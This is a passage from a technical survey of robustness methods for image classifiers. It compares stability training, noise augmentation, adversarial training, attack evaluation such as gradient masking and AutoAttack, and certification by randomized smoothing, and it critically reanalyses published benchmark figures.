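When both training and testing used Gaussian noise, augmenting every picture worked better than stability training at σ = 0.05, the realistic level, but worse at other levels. One of the four noise levels used in training was almost exactly 0.05, so augmentation had in effect trained the network for that test. Altering only half the pictures reduced the harm from bad settings but also worsened the best result. Doubling the number of training passes improved the worst augmented network considerably and the best one only slightly. Laermann and colleagues later write that stability training's best result beat augmentation's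 in the realistic range for every type of damage, which doesn't fit their own result at σ = 0.05.

Their evidence on sensitivity to settings is stronger. The worst augmented networks lost much of their accuracy even on clean pictures, while the results for stability training varied much less. This was true even though stability training was tested with 12 combinations of settings for Gaussian noise and augmentation with only eight. Some of augmentation's worst results may come from σ = 1, which hides most of the picture and which few engineers would choose. Stability training used the same noise levels, but its label loss was still computed on the clean pictures.

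The methods also differed on types of damage not used in training. In one experiment, the training copies had been shrunk and enlarged again, like thumbnails, and the test images were JPEG copies. Even the best network trained with data augmentation was nearly 10% less accurate than the network with no extra training. Stability training caused no loss of accuracy but brought little gain.

Stability training worked best with Gaussian noise as the training damage on every test in the noise group. On the JPEG compression and thumbnail resizing tests, Gaussian noise even did better than training on the same damage as in the test. Augmentation, by contrast, always did best when the training and test damage matched. The stability training results support the assumption behind the method that Gaussian noise can stand in for other accidental changes, and they agree with the JPEG results of Zheng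 and colleagues on ImageNet.

Training on noise, however, did not noticeably help with geometric changes such as rotations and displaced crops, and training on those changes did not help with noise. Stability training on displaced crops did improve accuracy on rotated pictures. When the researchers trained on Gaussian noise and rotation together, the symmetric version of stability training did best at every angle. Augmentation with the same pair improved accuracy at large angles but reduced it at the small ones that matter in practice.

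These experiments use one network and one dataset, without repeated runs, and most of the results appear only as curves. They are good evidence that stability training is the safer choice when nobody can tune the settings, but weaker evidence that it achieves higher accuracy than well-tuned augmentation.

### The PRBench comparison

PRBench is much larger. Zhang and colleagues trained 229 networks, covering 13 training methods, seven datasets and ten architectures. The methods included six forms of adversarial training, augmentation with uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise, and two methods aimed at probabilistic robustness. They did not include stability training. The methods with a consistency loss all search for the perturbation instead of drawing it at random.

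Their main conclusion is that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and usually by more than methods designed for that purpose. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for those methods. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, PGD training scored higher than noise augmentation at every noise level they tested. Noise augmentation kept much higher clean accuracy, at 93% to 94% compared with 83.8% for PGD training, but the version with uniform noise scored 0% under AutoAttack.

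The robustness score counts only pictures that the network labels correctly without noise. A network that labels 84% of clean pictures correctly, and still labels all of those correctly under noise, scores 100%. Zhang and colleagues defend leaving out the other 16% by citing the view that a picture the network already gets wrong should have a robustness of zero, but that view supports counting those pictures as zero. Their scores for attacks cover all test pictures, so the two kinds of score in the same table are not comparable.

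The table shows the published robustness score for Gaussian noise, followed by that score multiplied by the clean accuracy. The product is the share of all test pictures that the network labels correctly both with and without noise.

| Noise level | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise augmentation | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 96.2% / 91.2% | 99.2% / 92.6% | 99.5% / 83.4% |
| 0.08 | 61.9% / 58.7% | 92.2% / 86.1% | 96.7% / 81.0% |
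| 0.10 | 44.2% / 41.9% | 83.4% / 77.8% | 94.5% / 79.2% |
| 0.12 | 30.6% / 29.0% | 70.5% / 65.8% | 91.5% / 76.7% |

PGD training has the highest published score in every row. When all pictures are counted, noise augmentation is nine points more accurate than PGD training at the weakest noise level and five points more accurate at 0.08. PGD training overtakes it only at about 0.10. The product slightly understates accuracy under noise, because a network may by chance correctly classify a few noisy pictures that it gets wrong when they are clean.

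The results are similar for a stricter score, the share of pictures with a probabilistic robustness of at least 99% under weak uniform noise. PGD training scores 98.0% and ordinary training 89.8%. As shares of all test pictures, these become 82.2% and 85.2%, so a user who switched from ordinary to PGD training for protection against weak noise would get fewer dependable predictions.

Another figure in PRBench supports this. For PGD training at level 0.03, the published gap between training and test pictures is 11.4 points, but the test score is 99.6%. That would put the training score at 111%, so the gap must have been calculated over all pictures. Noise augmentation has a smaller gap (4.8 points with uniform noise), which Zhang and colleagues count in its favour and explain with a theoretical bound. But a small gap doesn't by itself show that a method works well. Ordinary training has a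 gap of only 2.5 points at level 0.12, where it does badly on both sets of pictures.

### What a noise level of 0.08 means

The level in PRBench is a radius γ, not a standard deviation. For uniform noise, each pixel value changes by a random amount between −γ and γ, which gives a standard deviation of 0.58γ. For Gaussian noise, the scores are a clue to how strong the noise is at a given level. All three networks in the table score almost the same under Gaussian noise at level 0.08 as under uniform noise at level 0.10. The scores are 61.9% and 61.7% for ordinary training, 92.2% and 92.1% for Gaussian noise augmentation, and 96.7% and 96.6% for PGD training.

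One would expect this if the program draws Gaussian noise with σ = γ and then clips it to the range from −γ to γ. The standard deviation would then be about 0.72γ, or 0.057 at level 0.08, almost the same as for uniform noise at level 0.10. The strongest Gaussian noise in the table would have a standard deviation of about 0.086, rather than 0.12, so these results would not be directly comparable with tests that use unclipped noise at the same nominal σ.

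### Larger networks change the ranking

PGD training's lead under strong noise depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues also trained five vision transformers on CIFAR-10, starting from networks already trained on other pictures. The table gives the share of all test pictures labelled correctly with and without uniform noise at level 0.12, the strongest in the benchmark.

| Network | Ordinary training | Uniform noise augmentation | PGD training |
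|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 44.6% | 66.4% | 79.5% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 70.2% | 74.6% | 75.0% |
| DeiT-Small | 81.4% | 85.1% | 83.3% |
| ViT-Small | 81.7% | 83.8% | 80.3% |
| ViT-Base | 80.3% | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| ViT-Large | 86.7% | 89.1% | 85.6% |

With ResNet-18, PGD training is 13 points ahead of noise augmentation. With the four larger transformers, noise augmentation beats PGD training, and for ViT-Small and ViT-Large even ordinary training does. These networks already resist noise fairly well, so adversarial training helps them less, yet it still lowers clean accuracy by about 10 points or more. PRBench is therefore evidence against using adversarial training on a large pretrained network when there is no attacker to worry about.

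### Why DiGN gives the opposite result

Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis call their method DiGN, for diverse Gaussian noise. It is stability training with the KL divergence and a new σ for each picture. On noise that DiGN had not trained on, they report gains of 4.2 to 18.4 percentage points over adversarial training and other methods. The largest gain was over adversarial training on CIFAR-100. The gains over PGD training on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet were 11.6 and 11.2 points. The smallest gain, on CIFAR-10, was over DeepAugment, which distorts pictures by passing them through an image-to-image network with altered internals.

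The table shows the CIFAR-100 results for ResNet-18. The last column is accuracy under noise divided by clean accuracy, which roughly approximates the PRBench score. AugMix trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | Noise ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 59.5% | 50.0% | 84% |
| AugMix | 76.4% | 57.0% | 75% |
| DeepAugment | 71.9% | 58.5% | 81% |
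| Noise augmentation | 67.8% | 65.5% | 97% |
| DiGN | 72.8% | 68.4% | 94% |

The choice of score can reverse a ranking here too. Noise augmentation keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy than DiGN does, even though DiGN labels more pictures correctly both with and without noise. But the choice of score can't fully explain the disagreement with PRBench, because PGD training is also far behind both methods in the last column.

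The strength of the training noise explains more. In PRBench, training noise stays within a radius of 8/255, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.031, while the test noise reaches nearly three times that. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, DiGN trains with σ up to 0.2. Noise augmentation with the same strong noise does nearly as well as DiGN, so most of DiGN's lead over adversarial training comes from the noise rather than the consistency loss. PRBench shows that weak training noise protects poorly against strong noise, but not that noise augmentation in general does worse than PGD training.

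*PRBench* and the DiGN paper used nearly the same adversarial baseline, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which is standard for attacks and was not tuned for noise. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis chose DiGN's σ and α to score well on noise. For every method, they also kept the weights with the best clean accuracy on the test set. A fairer comparison would tune the adversarial budget on noisy validation images too, which might narrow the gap.

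The type of noise also matters. On CIFAR-100 with shot noise, which imitates random variation in the light reaching a camera, PGD training reached 52.3% accuracy and DiGN reached 69.7%. With impulse noise, PGD training reached 37.8% and DiGN reached 66.0%. Impulse noise changes a few pixel values by far more than 8/255, so it lies well outside the perturbations that PGD training covers. Shot noise is so similar to Gaussian noise that it hardly counts as unseen for a network trained on Gaussian noise.

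Adversarial training gives more reliable confidence estimates. The expected calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, it was 29.3 percentage points for ordinary training, 3.9 for DiGN and 1.7 for PGD training. On CIFAR-100, it was 7.8 for DiGN, 6.2 for PGD training and 2.2 for TRADES. PGD training's values varied considerably between runs, but they give no reason to prefer DiGN on this measure.

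### Damage other than noise

Early attempts to make networks robust to image corruptions by training with Gaussian noise had mixed results. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) revisited the idea, tuning the noise's standard deviation σ and adding noise to only half of each batch to preserve accuracy on clean images. The gap between DiGN and PRBench shows why tuning σ matters.

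AugMix approaches the problem from another side. It makes two altered copies of each picture by applying random chains of operations, such as rotation, shearing and changes in contrast, and blending the results. The loss is

CE(p(x), y) + λ · JS(p(x), p(x₁), p(x₂))

where x₁ and x₂ are the altered copies, JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence and λ is usually 12. This is the loss of stability training with richer perturbations in place of Gaussian noise.

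Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis compared the two methods on all 18 corruption types with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network. They report one average for the three noise types and one for all 18. The average for the other 15 (blur, weather, digital processing and a few extras) can be calculated from these two.

| Training | CIFAR-10 noise | CIFAR-10 other damage | CIFAR-100 noise | CIFAR-100 other damage |
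|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.5% | 78% | 28.6% | 51% |
| DiGN | 90.0% | 84% | 66.0% | 58% |
| AugMix | 82.4% | 89% | 55.4% | 65% |
| DiGN and AugMix | 90.9% | 90% | 68.4% | 66% |

Training with Gaussian noise raises accuracy on other kinds of damage by about six points on both datasets, and AugMix raises it by about twice as much. Adding the two losses together gives the best result in every column, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 94.4%, slightly above ordinary training. The researchers believe AugMix mostly teaches the network to ignore gradual changes across a picture, while noise teaches it to ignore changes from one pixel to the next.

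Fog and reduced contrast are slow changes of this kind. Ford and colleagues found that networks trained with noise or with adversarial examples were less accurate on foggy and low-contrast pictures than an ordinary network. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis also list fog and contrast as weaknesses of training at a fixed noise level.

A likely reason that adversarial training lowers accuracy on foggy or low-contrast images is that the network learns to rely on strong contrasts and to ignore differences smaller than the budget of 8/255, about 0.031. If fog or poor light reduces the contrast of a picture to a tenth, a difference of 0.2 between an object and its background shrinks to 0.02, which the network has learned to ignore. An average over all corruptions would hide this loss behind the gains on noise.

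The noise can also be matched to the expected damage. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) used a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of tiny pictures of clothing. They measured how a given kind of damage changed the outputs of one layer, fitted Gaussian noise with the same correlations, and retrained the later layers with that noise added.

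Under strong motion blur, accuracy was 64% with the fitted noise, compared with 29% with uncorrelated noise and 30% with none. The noise had been fitted to blur of the same type and strength as in the test. Noise fitted to one kind of damage gave little or no protection against most others, and no version helped against elastic distortion. Fitted noise is therefore useful when an engineer knows what the damage will be and has examples of it, which is also when ordinary data augmentation works well.

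### Between the average and the worst case

Noise augmentation minimises the average loss over random perturbations, and adversarial training minimises the largest loss within the budget. Robey and colleagues proposed a method that lies between them. It minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share ρ of the perturbations:

CVaR = min over t of [ t + (1/ρ) · average of max(L(x + δ) − t, 0) ]

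The number t is a threshold, and only losses above it contribute to the average. Suppose a picture has ten noisy copies, eight with a loss of 0.1, one with 0.9 and one with 1.5. The average loss is 0.32 and the largest is 1.5. With ρ = 0.2, CVaR is the average of the two largest losses, 1.2. Setting ρ to 1 gives noise augmentation, and moving it towards 0 gives the worst case among the random draws. In practice, training uses 20 random draws, and the worst of them is much less harmful than a perturbation found by following the gradient.

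In *PRBench*, CVaR training did worse than uniform noise augmentation on clean images and at every noise level. The table gives the share of all CIFAR-10 test images that ResNet-18 labelled correctly with and without uniform noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Level 0.03 | Level 0.08 | Level 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise augmentation | 94.2% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| CVaR training | 89.9% | 88.7% | 78.9% | 61.4% |
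| AT-PR | 86.4% | 86.1% | 84.7% | 82.4% |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 87.2% | 85.7% | 82.9% |
| PGD training | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

Zhang and colleagues also found that the robustness score in Robey and colleagues' code includes pictures that the network misclassifies even when they are clean. Zhang and colleagues changed the calculation to match their own definition. The original calculation is more informative for a user who cares about all pictures.

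AT-PR comes at the problem from the adversarial side. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) gives its inner search as

max of k over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, such that every point within distance k of x + δ gets a wrong label

PGD training searches for the point with the highest loss, but that point may lie in a tiny pocket of errors that random noise would almost never hit. Removing the largest pocket should lower the error rate under noise more than removing a tiny one.

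The idea works to some extent, as AT-PR beats PGD training by about three points at each level in the table. KL-PGD does slightly better than AT-PR in about a sixth of the time, although it doesn't look for large pockets. Zhang and colleagues had included KL-PGD only to find out which part of TRADES makes it effective. The differences between AT-PR and KL-PGD are about a point or less and may be due to chance, since each method was run only once. Even so, the results give no reason to use the slower search.

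*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) introduces PAT, the newest method of this kind. PAT combines gradient steps with random noise to sample a range of harmful perturbations instead of always seeking the worst one. It then weights each picture in the batch in proportion to exp(−β · loss), which is meant to keep extreme cases from dominating. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and perturbations at level 0.2, PAT scored 80.6%, against 78.2% for AT-PR and 77.0% for PGD training. Its accuracy under a PGD attack was 32.5%, 13 points below that of PGD training.

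These robustness scores also seem to leave out pictures whose clean versions the network gets wrong, since the scores exceed 95% at level 0.1 for networks with a clean accuracy of about 82%. This matters less here than in the earlier comparison because PAT and PGD training have nearly the same clean accuracy. Across all pictures, PAT still leads PGD training at level 0.2, by 66.5% to 63.2%.

The weights probably contribute little to this. With the suggested β of 0.001, a picture with a loss of 5 gets 99.5% of the weight of a picture with no loss, so the weighted loss is almost a plain average. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless credit the weights with raising a wide network's score on CIFAR-100 from 64.0% to 67.1%. On ResNet-18, the same change made no difference (59.8% both times).

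Another experiment suggests that chance plays a large part. Adding the weights to FGSM training of the wide network on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 0% to 42.6%. Such tiny differences in weight could hardly prevent catastrophic overfitting. More likely, one run happened to collapse and the other didn't. Until repeated runs settle the question, the random search is the more plausible source of PAT's gain.

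## Results under deliberate attack

Measured accuracy on random noise converges as more noise samples are drawn, but measured accuracy under attack depends on how well the attack searches for inputs that cause errors. Some defences raise their measured robust accuracy by making this search harder instead of making the network more robust.

### How a network can hide its gradients

PGD and most other strong attacks follow the gradient of the loss. If the gradient is zero or misleading, these attacks fail even when a small harmful perturbation exists. Researchers call this gradient masking.

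The two-pixel classifier used earlier to explain PGD also shows how easily PGD can miss a perturbation that changes the label. The classifier's score is s = 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 1, so the picture (0.6, 0.3) scores 0.50. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, an attacker can lower the score by 0.70, enough to change the label. Multiplying the weights and the constant by 1,000 leaves every picture's label the same, and the same perturbation still works, taking the score from 500 to −200. But the gradient of the cross-entropy is proportional to the probability of the wrong label, which is now about e⁻⁵⁰⁰ and rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. PGD therefore never moves from its random start of (0.05, −0.02), and the test counts the picture as robust.

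The attacker can avoid this by lowering the margin, which is the raw score of the true label minus the highest other score. The margin's gradient doesn't fade as the network becomes more confident, so PGD finds the error in two steps, as it did before the change. Extra random starts also help here, because about one in ten lands close enough to the boundary to have a usable gradient. They help much less on an image with 3,072 pixel values, where random changes largely cancel out.

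Several signs suggest that a defence only hides its gradients:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack with the same budget.
- Perturbations made for a different network, or found without using gradients, succeed where PGD fails.
- Accuracy stays high as the budget grows. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture the same uniform grey, so no classifier can truly score above 10% on CIFAR-10.
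- Accuracy drops sharply when a varied set of attacks replaces PGD.

Running the same attack for longer may not reveal weaknesses that a different attack would. In Pan and Yao's tests of the single-step method SSAT on CIFAR-10, going from ten PGD steps to fifty lowered accuracy by only one point, while switching to AutoAttack lowered it by 14. The choice of attack can also change which method ranks higher. LIET was slightly behind PGD training with averaged weights under AutoAttack, but ahead of it under fifty-step PGD, by 56.0% to 54.2%.

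*Auto-ART* (2026), a toolkit for robustness testing, includes an automated check for gradient masking that detected 11 of 12 known cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 64% to 100%, so passing the check is only weak evidence that a defence is sound.

### What AutoAttack checks

AutoAttack combines four attacks that fail in different circumstances. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy, and the other lowers the margin divided by the spread of the scores, so multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't affect it. The third attack looks for the nearest input that the network labels differently. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, trying random changes to square patches and keeping those that help.

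A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so the score can be much lower than under any single attack. Suppose one attack succeeds on pictures 1 to 4 out of ten, and another on pictures 4 to 7. Robust accuracy is 60% under each attack alone but 30% under both, because both attacks fail only on pictures 8 to 10.

*RobustBench*, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, uses AutoAttack for its standard scores. Because AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, researchers may design defences that resist those attacks but few others. The leaderboard therefore also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, especially when AutoAttack warns that its score may be too high. RobustBench excludes most defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop for each input, because they often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the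 network more robust.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

An adaptive attack takes account of how a defence works. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) describes a defence that needs to be tested with one. It adds a second classifier to an adversarially trained network. This classifier compares the network's internal features for a picture with a typical feature vector, or prototype, for each class, and chooses the class with the nearest prototype. It builds the prototypes partly from the labels the original classifier predicts for the current batch. A small change to a picture usually doesn't change those labels, but occasionally it flips one, which makes the prototypes jump in a way that gradients don't capture.

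Wang warns that a simple test would give a false sense of security, and proposes running AutoAttack and also attacking several stand-ins for the full system, including the original classifier without the addition. An evaluator can test almost any component added to a finished network in the same way, by attacking the network without the component and checking whether the perturbed pictures also fool the complete system.

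Wang's starting observation needs similar care. An ordinarily trained ResNet-34 lost its accuracy under a small ℓ∞ attack, but kept much of it when a nearest-prototype layer replaced the usual output layer. Wang attributes this to the lower sensitivity of distances. But for a feature vector z and prototypes wₖ, the nearest prototype is also the one with the highest value of

2z · wₖ − ‖wₖ‖²

This is an ordinary linear layer with flat boundaries between classes, so measuring distance can't by itself move the boundary further away. Either training produced different features or the gradients became less useful to the attack, and testing only with AutoAttack's adaptive version of PGD can't show which.

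For a defence that adds fresh noise to each input, the attacker should average the gradient over many draws r₁ to rₙ:

(1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(θ, x + δ + rᵢ, y)

Suppose the gradient for one pixel value averages 1, with a standard deviation of 10 because of the noise. A single draw gives the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 100 draws raises this to 84%, and 400 draws to 98%. If every pixel value behaves this way and matters equally to a linear score, an FGSM step has 8% of its full effect with one draw and 95% with 400. An attack that uses one draw per step can therefore make a noisy classifier look much more robust than it is.

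### Stability training against FGSM

Laermann and colleagues made the most direct comparison of stability training with adversarial training under attack. They generated FGSM examples during training and used them in three ways: as the perturbed copies in stability training, as augmented pictures with their original labels, and in the mixed loss of Goodfellow and colleagues, which weights clean and perturbed pictures equally. They tried seven training strengths between 0.001 and 1 and then tested the networks with FGSM.

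Stability training on FGSM examples improved accuracy at every attack strength. Adversarial training gave little or no improvement against weak attacks but did best against medium ones. Selecting instead the adversarially trained network that did best at ε = 0.1 raised accuracy at medium and high strengths but lowered it somewhat at low ones. Selecting networks this way made almost no difference to stability training. Stability training with Gaussian noise also gave some protection, although the network had seen no attacks in training.

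The results at low strengths matter less than they seem to. The researchers chose ε = 0.001 as their realistic strength, but this is only about a quarter of the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record. Saving the attacked picture in such a file would remove most or all of the attack.

The comparison is also in doubt because augmentation did no better than ordinary training, even in the version that altered a random half of the pictures. That version's average loss is the same as the mixed loss, so the gap between augmentation and adversarial training probably comes from details of the training procedure or from chance. The researchers also kept the weights that were most accurate on clean validation pictures, which may have favoured the less robust stages of adversarial training.

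The largest problem with Laermann and colleagues' experiment is that it used FGSM as the attack. After catastrophic overfitting, a network trained on FGSM examples can resist FGSM and still have almost no robustness to PGD. Laermann and colleagues acknowledge that resistance to FGSM is a poor guide to resistance to attacks in general, and they offer their findings only as a sign of stability training's general robustness. Their experiment gives no reason to expect stability training to protect against PGD.

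### Noise in training is not enough

Better evidence comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, in which Li and colleagues combined stability training with noise at test time. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack for ℓ2 perturbations and PGD for ℓ∞, averaged the gradients over the noise, and assumed the attacker knew σ. To check for gradient masking, they also tested their network on perturbations made for an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues.

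With added noise of σ = 0.7 on handwritten digits and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, the classifier was slightly less accurate than TRADES under weak attacks but more accurate under strong ones. Without noise (σ = 0), it was vulnerable. Li and colleagues conclude that the noise is essential to their defence, and say they don't claim that stability training alone gives robustness to attack.

The paper describes the σ = 0 case only as a model without added noise. If the noise was also removed from training, the stability loss had no noisy inputs to compare with clean ones, and the baseline was an ordinary network. The experiment would then show that noise matters without separating its effect in training from its effect at test time.

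In 2017, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat proposed training with Gaussian noise as a defence against attacks. Li and colleagues recount that Carlini and Wagner then showed that this defence didn't work. In *PRBench*, a network trained on uniform noise scored 0% under AutoAttack.

A consistency loss can fail under attack even when the perturbations come from a search instead of random noise. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) works this way, and Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye broke it in 2018, the year it appeared. The loss compares outputs only at the points the search reaches, so if the search is weak, training can make those outputs agree while leaving worse perturbations elsewhere in the budget. The loss itself is not necessarily the cause, since the version of ALP in *PRBench* did about as well as PGD training under AutoAttack.

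### Noise shaped to the attack

Noise can work better when its shape matches the changes that an attack causes inside the network. Preble and colleagues applied their fitted noise, described earlier for motion blur, to attacks on Fashion-MNIST, this time fitting it to the changes that attacks caused in the outputs of the second convolutional layer. They kept the noise on at test time. The table shows accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.16, averaged over ten runs.

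| Noise in the layer | AutoAttack's version of PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6% |
| Equal and uncorrelated | 4% | 59% |
| Fitted to each output separately | 8% | 71% |
| Fitted with correlations | 33% | 75% |

Most of the benefit against the gradient attack came from the correlations. The noise also helped when the researchers fitted it to the changes caused by Gaussian noise on the input instead of those caused by the attack. The network then had 69% accuracy at a budget of 0.04, compared with 72% for noise fitted to the attack, and 33% at a budget of 0.18, compared with 25%.

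Adversarial training still worked better. Under PGD with a budget of 0.1, it reached 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for the best-known setting of the fitted noise. Preble and colleagues point out that adversarial training adjusts all of the network's weights, while their method freezes the early layers. The true gap may be wider. Attacking a noisy layer, like attacking noisy inputs, requires gradients averaged over several draws of the noise, so if PGD used only one draw per step, the 57% figure is too high.

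### The best scores so far

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the RobustBench results for 186 robust networks in July 2026. The highest scores under AutoAttack were:

| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

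The ImageNet budget is half the size of the ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, so the scores don't show which dataset is easier to defend. The newest entry on the leaderboard is from 2024, and better networks may exist elsewhere.

All four records come from adversarially trained networks with an extra processing step. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) take a trained network and measure the average and standard deviation of the values in each channel before each activation function. They then replace every value close to its channel's average with that average, so small changes near the average have no effect. This raised robust accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.6% to 62.1% on ImageNet, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

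Some of that gain may come from gradient masking. The new step has zero gradient wherever it replaces a value with an average, as Amini and colleagues note in explaining why they don't train with it. Square Attack doesn't need gradients, but it is only one part of AutoAttack. An adaptive test would ignore the step when computing gradients, or make perturbations for the original network and try them on the modified one. Without such a test, 73.7% and 59.6% are the safer figures for what adversarial training itself has achieved.

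*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the 73.7% network for CIFAR-10. It was trained with the TRADES loss with β = 5, ten PGD steps of 2/255 and weight averaging. This is close to the standard recipe, but the network is much larger than ResNet-18, and its training data contained seven synthetic images for every real one.

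Network size and data therefore explain much of the gap between this result and the roughly 50% that ResNet-18 reaches without extra pictures. Pan and Yao criticise leaderboards for mixing differences in size and data with differences in training method. They also warn that a very large set of generated pictures may resemble the test set closely enough to inflate the scores. A high RobustBench rank is good evidence that a complete recipe works, but weak evidence that its loss is better than another recipe's.

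Robust accuracy of 100% on CIFAR-10 may not be a sensible target. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data, and predicted from the trend that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They then showed three people the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong. On average, the people labelled about 64% of them correctly. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%.

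The researchers classed 727 of the attacked pictures as invalid because people, with GPT-4 as a fourth judge, could not reliably recognise the original object. The attack had turned some of them into convincing pictures of something else. Excluding all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

All three people belonged to the research team. They also made mistakes on the clean versions, so some of the 727 pictures may have been hard to recognise before the attack. Even so, the study shows that an ℓ∞ perturbation of at most 8/255 can change what a CIFAR-10 picture depicts, and failing to classify an object that is no longer visible shouldn't count against a network.

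### Norms and budgets outside the training

Adversarial training protects most reliably within the perturbation budget used to train the network. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one in the same norm does, so a network's robust accuracy can't be lower at the smaller budget if the attack finds the true worst case. But a different network trained for the smaller budget may do better at that budget, as Laermann and colleagues' results at low strengths suggest. Above the training budget, protection can disappear quickly, as Mądry and colleagues found on handwritten digits.

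Robustness in one norm guarantees little robustness in another. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5 can change a single pixel value by 0.5, which is about 16 times an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A CIFAR-10 network that is robust throughout that ℓ∞ budget is therefore guaranteed to withstand ℓ2 perturbations only up to a length of 0.031. Conversely, robustness to every ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5 guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255.

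Real networks may do better than these guarantees, but the loss can still be large. *Auto-ART* reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points across ten networks. This appears to be the drop in robust accuracy when the attacker can choose among several norms. The best CIFAR-10 scores on RobustBench, 75.3% for ℓ∞ and 87.3% for ℓ2, also belong to different networks, so they don't show that one network can achieve both. If an attacker can choose the norm, the evaluator should run attacks in each norm and count a picture as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them.

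## Adding noise at test time to get a guarantee

Measuring robust accuracy with attacks gives only an upper bound, because a better attack may find errors that the first one missed. Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound instead. It adds Gaussian noise to images at test time as well as during training, which makes it possible to prove that no perturbation below a certain ℓ2 length can change the prediction.

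The method can start from any classifier f, which the literature calls the base classifier. It turns f into a smoothed classifier g, which labels many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P[f(x + r) = c], with every entry of r drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ

The first proofs gave smaller radii than necessary. According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), Lecuyer and colleagues adapted results from differential privacy, a theory about protecting personal data, and Li and colleagues then obtained a larger radius with a different measure of divergence. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the largest radius that the same information allows.

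### The theorem and why it holds

Suppose f gives class A to a share p of the noisy copies of x, and p is more than one half. The theorem states that g returns A for every perturbed picture x + δ with

‖δ‖₂ < R, where R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

R is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The proof has four steps:

1. Moving the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The label stays the same if f still gives A to more than half of the moved cloud.
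2. The proof assumes nothing about f except p. It therefore looks for the worst possible f, one that gives A to a share p of the original cloud but to as little of the moved cloud as possible.
3. This worst classifier gives the other label to the points furthest along δ, since these are rare in the original cloud but much more common in the moved one. Its boundary is therefore flat and perpendicular to δ. The argument resembles the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests.
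4. The boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, and the move brings the centre of the cloud closer to it by ‖δ‖. The share of A becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is more than one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius is 0.58. A perturbation of length 0.3 could lower A's share to 87% at worst. On CIFAR-10, the radius also covers every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.58/√3072, or about 2.7/255.

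Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate how far a picture is from the nearest error. For a given error rate in noise, a flat boundary puts the base classifier's nearest error as far away as possible. The same flat boundary is the worst case for the smoothed classifier, and any other shape gives at least as much protection.

We can check the theorem on the two-pixel classifier used earlier to explain PGD. Its score is 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 1, so the picture (0.6, 0.3) scores 0.5 and lies 0.1 from the boundary. Noise with σ = 0.1 shifts the score with a standard deviation of 0.5, so 84.1% of noisy copies keep the label and the certified radius is 0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.841) = 0.1. With σ = 0.05, 97.7% keep it, and the radius is again 0.1. The certified radius equals the true distance both times, and adding more noise doesn't increase it. Smoothing helps a neural network because the network has small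 pockets of error near a picture that are too small to change the majority vote.

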